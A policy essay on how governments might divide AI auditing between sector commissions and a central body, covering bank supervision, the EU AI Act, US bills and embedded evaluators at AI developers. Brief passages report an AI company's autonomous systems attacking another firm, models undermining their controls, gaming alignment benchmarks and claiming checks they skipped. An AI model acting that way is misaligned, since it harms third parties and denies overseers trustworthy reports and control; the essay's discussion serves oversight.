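Setting the same acceptable error rate for every sector can be a mistake, because the same error can do more harm in one sector than in another. A false alarm from a fraud detector might stop someone's rent payment at a bank but only delay a claim at an insurer. Auditors should choose samples and report uncertainty in the same way across sectors, but the acceptable error rate should depend on the harm.

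Common methods may still not be enough. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied American state-chartered banks. A state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, take turns examining many of these banks every 12 or 18 months. Both rate the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements.

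This rotation is useful for research because a bank in the programme can't choose which supervisor comes next. If federal examiners consistently give worse ratings to the same banks, the reason is unlikely to be that they keep arriving in bad years. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings within each bank from 1996 to 2010, leaving out banks with no rotation.

Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 per cent. For banks that alternated between the Federal Reserve and a state, the shares were 73 and 27 per cent. State supervisors also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The average bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal visit and recovered somewhat after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Some banks seemed to tidy up their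 accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. States with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their failed banks cost more to wind up. These are correlations, and states can differ in other ways. In the journal version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) conclude only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" how well regulation works.

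The study shows that two bodies can apply identical rules to the same firm and reach different results for years. It compares two levels of government in a single field, so it can't show whether one AI authority would be better than ten commissions. For AI, such differences are most likely in the governance audit, which relies on judgements about management. A transport commission that worried about jobs at a struggling car maker might become lenient for the same reason as a state bank supervisor, and so might a commission with too few staff.

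The researchers could measure leniency only because two bodies examined the same banks. A central authority's recruitment department might be too lenient for a decade, with no other auditor to compare it with. Under either design, some products would therefore need two separate audits.

### Gaps and overlaps

Any list of sectors leaves something out. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers doesn't obviously belong to medicine, education or entertainment, so each of those three commissions could expect another to deal with it. All three could also claim it, and the company might have to pay for three audits. A central authority would not have these problems between its own departments, as long as the law defines AI clearly enough to show what the authority covers.

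A central authority would still share jurisdiction with older regulators. In the United States, a new AI authority that licensed X-ray tools would overlap with the FDA. Congress could transfer responsibility for diagnostic software to the AI authority, but then two agencies would be responsible for a scanner with AI built into it. A central authority replaces the boundaries between sectors with one between AI and everything else, which becomes harder to draw as companies put AI into more products.

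A British inquiry shows what can happen when several bodies share the regulation of one activity. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the regulation of construction was too complex and fragmented. Different government departments were responsible for building rules, construction products and fire services. Councils and private inspectors checked building work, while commercial organisations tested and certified materials. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would answer to one minister.

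Fragmentation was only part of the explanation. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products behaved in a fire, which they might have tried under a single regulator too. But several organisations had each held some of the evidence, and none was clearly responsible for combining it.

The government agreed in February 2025 to create a single regulator. As a first step, in January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on high-rise blocks, out of the national workplace safety agency and into a new body. But the government refused to let the single regulator test and certify products itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. The same reasoning supports keeping AI auditors separate from the officials who license products.

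The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton, examined overlaps between the bodies that regulate nuclear projects. A new nuclear power station needs permission from a nuclear safety regulator, environmental regulators and planning authorities, and defence sites have their own regulator. In its final report that November, the taskforce concluded that this system had become slow, costly and too focused on procedure, and recommended a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to bring the main decisions together. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days and promised a detailed plan. Environmental groups objected to proposals that they thought would weaken wildlife protection.

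The taskforce made a good case that overlap causes delay, but this does not show that a single decision-maker would be as safe, since a second regulator sometimes catches what the first one missed. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision of American banks became more lenient when the two supervisors began taking turns instead of both taking part every time.

Both inquiries recommended one strong body for a single field, construction in one case and nuclear power in the other. Neither suggested that the same regulator should approve tower blocks and reactors, so they don't support a central AI authority. For AI, the closest lesson is that one commission should be responsible for the whole X-ray tool, including its security, updates and use on the ward, rather than several bodies sharing that responsibility.

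### Cost and speed

Ten separate commissions would each need their own managers, lawyers and secure computers. In a hypothetical example, each commission spends $4 million a year on these, while a single central authority spends $10 million. Each audit costs another $100,000 in either system. With 1,000 audits a year, the commissions cost $140 million in total, 27 per cent more than the central authority's $110 million. With only 100 audits, the commissions cost $50 million and the central authority $20 million. Separate commissions would therefore be expensive for a small country, or one that licenses only a few dangerous products, but the extra cost might be tolerable for a large market.

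The effect on waiting times can be much greater. Suppose each commission has one audit team that can finish 20 audits a year, and 18 companies apply to each commission every year. Queues build up even though each team has spare capacity, because applications arrive at random and some audits take far longer than others. On the standard assumptions of queueing theory, a company would wait more than five months on average for its audit to begin.

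If the same ten teams worked through a single queue, the average wait would fall to about 12 days. A company would have to wait only when all ten teams were busy, whereas under separate commissions a transport team might sit idle while medical applications piled up.

A central authority could realistically shorten the queue for everyone by sharing teams for the parts of an audit that don't depend much on the field, such as security testing. The other parts need specialists, because a team that spent last month on lorries shouldn't be judging X-ray tools this month. If the authority gave each of ten fields its own specialist team, it would have ten queues, and the waits would be as long as under separate commissions.

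A problem at a single central authority can also delay applications in every sector. The Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the Grenfell Tower fire, has to approve plans for new high-rise blocks in England before construction starts. The target was 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than twice as long, and developers had no other body to apply to. With separate commissions, a backlog in medicine would at least not delay applications in recruitment.

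### How far would one mistake spread?

A central authority might decide that software updates need no new audit if they leave a product's average accuracy unchanged. That rule would let through an X-ray tool that had become less accurate for elderly patients, a shortlisting tool that had become less fair to older applicants, and a lending model that had become less fair to rural applicants. If ten commissions each set their own rule, a few would probably choose a better one, and the contrast might expose the mistake.

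A central authority can, however, correct a mistake everywhere within a day of discovering it, while ten commissions might each have to discover the same mistake separately, after people in each sector have been harmed. A central authority is therefore the better choice if mistakes are easy to notice, and separate commissions are better if mistakes can stay hidden until somebody compares results, as mistakes in hiring often do.

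The closest real example of a central authority is probably Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which replaced several specialist regulators. By the end of 2001 it was responsible for banks, insurers, investment firms and much else. In September 2007 Britain had its first bank run in more than a century, when customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets.

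The internal auditors of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) reported in March 2008 that too few people had been supervising Northern Rock, that senior staff had not checked their work properly, and that supervisors had failed to press the bank's managers about weaknesses in its business. In a later report on the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA acknowledged that it had paid too much attention to how firms treated customers and too little to whether banks were sound. In 2013 Parliament abolished the FSA and divided its work between one regulator for the soundness of banks and insurers and another for conduct.

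Merging the regulators had therefore not guaranteed that anyone would examine the most dangerous firm closely. An AI authority could make the same mistake if public anger about chatbots led it to move its best auditors off medical tools. But the FSA's size can't explain all of its failure. It also worked at a time when politicians wanted light regulation, and it shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England.

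Divided regulators did no better in the same crisis. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008 while two federal agencies were overseeing it. Agarwal and colleagues recount that a congressional investigation largely blamed the agencies' inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action. Together, the cases suggest that restructuring regulators is a poor substitute for having enough staff who are willing to confront a powerful company.

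### Hub-and-spoke as a third option

In a hub-and-spoke system for AI, the sector commissions would be the spokes. They would decide what to test and would write the findings. The hub would keep whatever is expensive or wasteful to duplicate, such as specialist engineers, secure computers, statistical methods and a shared register of failures.

The X-ray company would send its application to the hub, which would assign it to the medical commission. The commission's clinicians would design the test and obtain images from hospitals. Engineers on loan from the hub would examine the trained network and check whether the sample was large enough. The commission would then report to the licensing authority, and the hub would tell the other commissions about any fault that might affect the products they audit. If no commission was clearly responsible for a product, such as the companion chatbot,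 the hub would audit it until the government assigned it to one.

This would provide much of the benefit of pooled talent while leaving the judgement about hospitals to people who know them, which makes it a sensible default for a large country. One risk is that engineers won't be available when a commission needs them. The Building Safety Regulator originally put together a team for each application from its own staff, building inspectors and fire services, and the difficulty of assembling these teams contributed to its delays. It later brought more of the specialists in-house. An AI hub could cause similar delays if all ten commissions wanted its security experts in the same month. Each commission should probably keep at least two engineers of its own, so that ordinary audits can continue while the hub is busy.

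The hub's authority is harder to settle. If it offers only guidance, as in Google DeepMind's proposal, a commission under pressure from its industry can ignore it. If it can overturn a commission's findings, companies will take every dispute to the hub, and it will gradually become a central authority. As a compromise, the hub could order a second audit by different people and publish both results, but not rewrite the first. The bank study is a reason to order second audits often, since two bodies with the same manual may still have different standards.

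Each side might also rely on the other to run a check, so that neither does. The medical commission might assume that the hub's engineers had checked for bias against elderly patients, while the engineers assumed that the clinicians had. The FAA had the expertise to question MCAS, but key engineers there did not know that it had changed. The law should make the commission responsible for the whole report, and every report should list who checked what.

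Finally, a hub brings back some of the risk of a central mistake. If all ten commissions use its software to measure accuracy and that software has a bug, they will all report the wrong figures. Commissions should therefore be free to run their own checks and to depart from a shared method if they publish their reasons.

A small country may be unable to run separate commissions. With 12 capable engineers and 30 applications a year, it could not staff ten of them, so the hub would have to do most of the auditing itself with part-time advisers from each field. The country could set up a separate commission for medicine first, once there were enough medical products to keep a full team busy.

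## What happens when one AI model is used in every sector?

A medical commission in a small country would soon examine products that share a model with products in other fields. Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. One company uses it in a triage tool that assesses from patients' messages how urgently they need care. Another uses it to screen loan applications, and a third uses it to tutor schoolchildren. If the model sometimes overlooks decimal points, the triage tool may read a dose of 2.5 milligrams as 25, the loan screener may overstate an applicant's income, and the tutor may mark correct answers wrong. Three commissions would have to find the same fault separately, and none of the three companies could retrain the model to fix it.

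Some dangers aren't specific to any one sector. A model that can help people break into computer networks is dangerous even if nobody has built a product for that purpose, because an attacker can use a chatbot. Danger can also arise inside the company that develops the model. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

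### Auditing the developer, the model and the application

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose separate audits of the developer's governance, the model, and each application. They leave open who should do the auditing, but they point out that the audits require different skills and that application auditors typically need to know the field. They also suggest that existing checks on medical devices could include the application audit. It therefore makes sense for a central body to audit the developer's governance and the model, and for the sector commissions to audit the applications.

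| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | Suggested auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's management, incentives and records | Staff, premises, documents and training data | Central body |
| Model | What the model can and can't do before anyone adapts it | The trained model and its training data | Central body |
| Application | The product's purpose and its effects on people | Often only its inputs and outputs | Sector commission |

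Governance auditors would review the developer's management and compile a dated record of the model's design, training and testing. The medical commission could learn from this record which uses the developer intended and which it forbids.

Model auditors have a harder job, because the model they test doesn't yet have a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest trying it on many possible uses and combining the results. Auditors would measure at least its performance, its handling of unusual inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private data from it. One truthfulness test they describe has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including health care and politics. They note that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. The commission for education would therefore have to test the tutor on the subjects it teaches.

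In an application audit, auditors first check that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. They then study the product's effects on different groups of people, before and after release. Black-box access is often enough for this.

The layers of auditing are useful only if the auditors share their results. If the central body finds that the model misreads decimals, the medical commission can add hundreds of drug doses to its test of the triage tool. If hospitals later report dangerous mistakes, the commission can pass the reports to the developer, and the governance auditors can check whether its engineers acted on them.

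Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that develops and distributes language models, but would use application audits more selectively. Sector licensing would rely more on application audits, because the licence covers the application.

### The case for auditing only uses

There is a good case for Francesca Rossi's view that auditors should examine uses of AI and leave research alone. The same fault can be deadly in one product and harmless in another. A model that confuses two drugs should not advise nurses, but it may be good at sorting parcels. Model auditors also often lack an agreed standard. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and varies between jurisdictions, which makes it hard to measure in a model with no particular use.

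Mökander and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, because auditors can check a product at several stages of its supply chain. Some risks are easiest to reduce early. For example, the developer chooses the training data, and a tutoring company that buys access to the model usually can't inspect or change that data. They cite a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs and made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. After the study came out, all the providers quickly improved their software, which suggests that they could have found and fixed the problem earlier.

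Rossi's approach of auditing only uses works well for the X-ray tool, whose model does only one thing, but it leaves too much unexamined in a general-purpose model. The police already pursue people who commit crimes with AI, but that is little help when an autonomous system inside an AI company attacks another company.

### Testing each model once

Shared model audits would also save a lot of work. Suppose a country has 10 general-purpose models and 200 applications, 20 per model. Testing a model takes one auditor 30 days, and testing each application takes another 20.

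If the commissions fully audit every application, each audit takes 50 person-days, for a total of 10,000. If a central body instead tests each model once and shares the results, the models take 300 person-days and the applications take 4,000, for a total of 4,300. At 220 working days a year, the first system needs about 45 auditors and the second about 20. The saving comes entirely from not testing the same model 20 times. A model with only one application would take 50 person-days under either system, so the commission for that sector might as well test both the model and the application.

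A shared audit makes this saving, but any serious fault it misses reaches 20 applications on average. Suppose each test of a model has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. With separate audits, about 4 of the 20 audit teams would miss it, but the other 16 would find it and could warn them. With one shared audit, there is a 20 per cent chance that all 20 applications go on sale with a fault that no auditor knows about.

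That comparison somewhat understates the value of the shared audit, because it assumes the 20 separate teams make independent mistakes. If they all ran the same public benchmarks, they would probably miss many of the same faults. A better use of the time saved would be to have a second team test each model with its own methods. This would add 300 person-days, for a total of 4,600. If the two teams' mistakes were independent, it would cut the chance of missing the fault from 20 to 4 per cent.

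When auditors find a fault in a shared model, each commission should check whether it matters in its own field. Suspending the model would shut down all 20 applications, including those that the fault doesn't affect. The licensing authority might suspend the triage tool at once, give the loan company a month to add a check on income, and leave the tutor on sale with a warning to teachers. But if a model helps people attack computer networks, restricting one application would not stop them from using another, so the authority would need the power to restrict access to the model itself.

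Mökander and colleagues point out that people continually retrain publicly downloadable models and post new versions online, which makes it hard to decide when an audit is due. If a lender downloaded an audited model and retrained it on its own loan records, the original audit could be a poor guide to how the new version behaves. The finance commission would have to treat the new version as the lender's own model and test it separately.

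### When the developer updates the model

An update to a shared model can change a licensed product even if the company selling the product changes nothing. For example, a tutoring company may send each child's question to the developer's computers and show the child the reply. If the developer replaces the model overnight, a different model answers the children's questions the next morning.

In the example above, repeating every test after an update to one model would take 1,000 person-days with separate audits (20 applications at 50 person-days each) and 430 with a shared one. Retesting after updates to all 10 models would take as many person-days as the original audits. If each developer released four updates a year, the first-year total would be five times that of the original audits alone.

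The auditors could avoid most of this work by keeping their application tests and rerunning them after each update. Suppose a rerun takes 2 person-days instead of 20, but the updated model still needs a full test.

| Work | Separate audits, person-days | Shared model audits, person-days |
|---|---|---|
| First audit of everything | 10,000 | 4,300 |
| Full repeat after one update to one model | 1,000 | 430 |
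| First audit, then full repeats after four updates to every model | 50,000 | 21,500 |
| First audit, then two-day application reruns after the same updates | 35,600 | 7,100 |

With reruns, the shared system would need about 32 auditors in the first year, and the separate system about 162. Sharing saves more work when updates are frequent, because separate commissions have to repeat the 30-day model test for every application after each update.

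A rerun checks only what the auditors thought to test the first time. If an update leads the tutor to give children medical advice, a test of arithmetic problems won't reveal it. The central body should therefore tell the commissions which of the model's abilities have changed, so they can decide which applications need a full audit.

The commissions also need time for these reruns. A developer could be required to give 30 days' notice of an update and keep the old version running until the commissions finish. The application licence alone can't impose this duty, because the developer may not hold one. Either the statute must bind developers directly, or every company that builds on a model must get the same promise in its contract with the developer. A small tutoring company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer, so a statutory duty seems better. It would need an exception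 for urgent security fixes.

### Agents that cross sectors within one task

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that such agents fit poorly into the European Union's AI Act, which rests on the assumptions that an AI system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among people with distinct roles.

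Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its makers intend it for one of eight listed areas, such as education. A general assistant might have no such intended use and still do work in several of these areas because a user asked it to.

For example, a patient who needs an operation might ask an agent to make all the arrangements. The agent reads the hospital's letter, applies for a loan to cover lost wages, and tells the employer when the patient will return. If it misreads a recovery time of 10 weeks as 10 days, the patient will borrow too little and the employer will expect them back too soon. The finance commission might find nothing wrong with the loan application, because the agent filled it in correctly from the figures it had.

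Even if each commission requires high accuracy in its own field, mistakes can add up over the whole task. If the agent gets each of the three steps right 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 14 per cent of cases. With ten steps, the figure rises to 40 per cent. Somebody therefore has to test whole tasks, and a central body is the obvious choice because no single commission is responsible for all the steps.

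Naming a lead commission would help with a product that always affects the same two sectors, but an agent may choose its own steps, so nobody can list in advance every sector it will affect. It might be better to license particular actions. The finance commission could let agents prepare loan applications but require the user to approve each one before the agent sends it. The medical commission could let agents book appointments but not cancel treatment. The rules would apply to any agent that takes these actions, however its developer describes the agent. Agents would also have to log their actions, so that investigators could trace a bad loan to, for example, a letter the agent misread.

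A test in one setting may also be a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a commission should still test them with users who are trying to take advantage of them.

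Agents also make it harder to decide which regulator should act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents make the division of work between national authorities and the EU's central AI Office less clear, and that occasional checks don't equip regulators to intervene while an agent is acting. Several companies may also share responsibility for one mistake. The model's developer may not know what tools the agent has, and the company using the agent may not know the model's weaknesses. Sector commissions would add up to ten more bodies, and information could get lost between them.

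### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already examine general-purpose models before release, under agreements with the developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "embedded evaluators", who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although it would prefer pooled or government funding.

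On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

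METR soon faced these limits in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they can't fully check METR's reasoning.

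OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors, each of which has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
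- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access Transluce will get is not comparable. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the reasoning the models write before they answer. OpenAI approves these staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI will cover costs such as computing but will not otherwise pay Transluce.

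Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

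The rules on publication are mixed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can tell readers. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

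### Could a sector commission rely on their reports?

A sector commission could learn a lot from these evaluators, but a good report from them couldn't replace its own audit. They mostly study whether a model deceives people, escapes control or speeds up AI research. The medical commission needs to know whether the triage tool recognises a heart attack in a patient who describes it as indigestion, and a model that passes every test for deception might still miss it.

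The evaluators may also have examined a different version of the model from the one in the product. METR's work at OpenAI concerns one training run, and the triage company may be using an older model or a later update. Before relying on the report, a commission would have to check that it covers the exact version in the product. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models matters less to sector commissions than to a central body worried about attacks from inside a developer, because companies build their products on released models.

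Researchers also still lack settled ways of measuring some of these risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that outsiders can cleanly verify. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. METR itself once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

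For now, a commission could use the reports to decide what to test. If METR found that a model sometimes reports doing checks that it skipped, the medical commission could give the triage tool 200 patient records with the allergy list missing and count how often the tool reported that it had checked for allergies. The commission would test the product even if the report on its model was good, and would test it more strictly if the report was bad.

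Redactions are easier to deal with. A central body with statutory powers could read the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public and give the commissions a confidential summary of anything relevant to their fields. It could also appoint and pay the evaluators itself. The current agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results might not renew them.

Some developers may never invite outside evaluators to examine their models. If a commission gave companies credit for building on a model that METR had examined, it would favour developers that can afford to host evaluators, and small rivals might lose customers even if their models were just as safe. The central body would have to test the unexamined models itself, at 30 person-days each in the earlier example, before the commissions could compare products fairly.

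## How have governments divided the work so far?

No government has a central body that tests general-purpose models for a set of sector commissions, but several have divided parts of this work among companies, private assessors, existing regulators and new offices. The table compares six arrangements, one of which, Brazil's, is still a bill.

| Place | Who examines AI products | Who permits them | Who coordinates |
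|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company itself or a notified body | Usually no government office | The AI Office and a board of national representatives |
| United States | Existing agencies, in some fields | The same agencies | No permanent AI regulator |
| Britain | Existing regulators, in some fields | The same regulators | Government guidance and a forum of four regulators |
| Brazil (bill) | Mostly the company, under sector authorities | No general permit | The data protection authority |
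| China | The company, then the internet regulator | The internet regulator, for public generative AI | The same regulator |
| Malta | Registered private auditors | Sector authorities, if they demand an audit | A technology authority |

### Who checks a product under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) covers all fields. It bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for, and this largely determines who checks it.

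European product laws already require an outside check of many medical devices, lifts and other goods before sale. If an AI system is one of these products, or a part that keeps one safe, the check also covers the AI Act's requirements. The X-ray tool would take this route, because the medical device rules require a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. That body would examine the tool's AI and the company's quality management at the same time.

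The Act also lists eight sensitive areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. In all of them except biometrics, the company assesses its own system without a notified body. For biometrics, which includes face recognition, the company needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official standards.

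Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants would check its own product, which is not an audit. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) read the original proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under another name. They asked for stronger safeguards where companies rely on internal checks, but the final Act still relies on them in most of the listed high-risk areas.

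The Act thus omits an outside check on hiring tools, where a recruitment commission would be most useful. This is probably because Europe already had notified bodies for medical devices, while hardly anyone had experience of assessing hiring tools.

### Approval to sell without a licence

A company that needs a notified body can usually choose one, as PIP did for its breast implants, and pays for the assessment. If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The company then signs a declaration that the product meets the rules and puts the CE mark on it.

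The company needs this approval to sell, but no government office grants it, so it isn't strictly a licence. It is closer to American hospital accreditation, in which passing a private body's review is normally enough. For a shortlisting tool, the company signs the approval itself.

Officials do the assessing in one case, when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment. A public market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body.

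These authorities otherwise do most of their work after a product goes on sale, when they can restrict it or order a recall. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fit in with the Act's other institutions. In each country, notifying authorities approve and oversee the notified bodies. National representatives sit on the AI Board, which coordinates the authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The paper describes the office as having some freedom in practice but no formal independence.

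This is a kind of hub-and-spoke arrangement, but the spokes divide the work by country as well as by field. Authorities in Portugal and Poland could supervise similar shortlisting tools and judge the same weakness differently, much as state and federal supervisors did with American banks.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had started. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

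The European Union postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that many of the standards and procedures are still being prepared. Because of the delay, a company doesn't need an AI Act assessment to sell a high-risk system in December 2026. The X-ray tool still needs its medical device certificate, but the shortlisting tool needs nothing comparable.

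Some products will be exempt for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a shortlisting tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without an assessment until it makes a significant change. A rival that launches a week later has to comply from the start. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve mediocre ones. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

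The amendments also deal with a shortage of assessors. A notified body that already checks medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in them if officials have checked its independence and competence under the older rules. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows, one application can cover both laws.

The designation will use a list of codes to specify the assessor's fields and technologies. An assessor of the X-ray tool would need one code for medical devices and another for systems that process images. This sensibly requires knowledge of both hospitals and models. The list is less precise about newer systems, since it puts AI agents in a catch-all category for "emerging" technologies.

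### Moving work to the sectors and to the centre

The Omnibus gives sector law a larger role in product safety. It removes machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation already works this way, through rules that EASA helps draft.

For medical devices and other products that stay under the Act, the Commission can waive particular requirements if the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A medical device company might then have to follow only one set of record-keeping rules, for example. The amendments also confirm that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the sector's law lets manufacturers assess their own products by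 following official standards, they may still do so, as long as they also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office more power over products built on general-purpose models. The office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure, and some systems used by banks, police and courts.

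If a developer used its own model to build a tutor for schoolchildren, the AI Office would supervise the tutor. If an independent company built a tutor on the same model, a national authority would supervise it. If the developer turned the model into a medical device, supervision would also stay with national authorities. Two supervisors could therefore be dealing with the same fault at the same time.

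Under the law, a national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Four months is slow for a product whose developer may replace the model several times a year. Once it acts, though, the Office can enter business premises, order access to a system, appoint outside auditors and impose fines.

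The AI Office is also responsible for assessing the high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside check before sale. The Commission has to entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and can lose the work at once if they do it badly. The company still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, which removes part of the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. This change will probably matter mostly for biometric systems, because companies can assess their own systems in the other listed areas and national authorities still supervise most regulated products.

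### The American bills of December 2026

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Agencies such as the FDA and the FAA use powers from older laws, and states make many of the binding rules. The work is already divided by sector, but with large gaps. For example, the FDA would examine the X-ray tool before sale, but no federal agency would examine the shortlisting tool.

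The federal government has recently focused on the most advanced models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new ones, according to Roll Call. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Hashim and colleagues also compare three proposals in Congress, none of which is law: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had been circulating a fourth proposal, a confidential draft bill, in Congress when Politico published it in October.

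| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
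| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Block a model after showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

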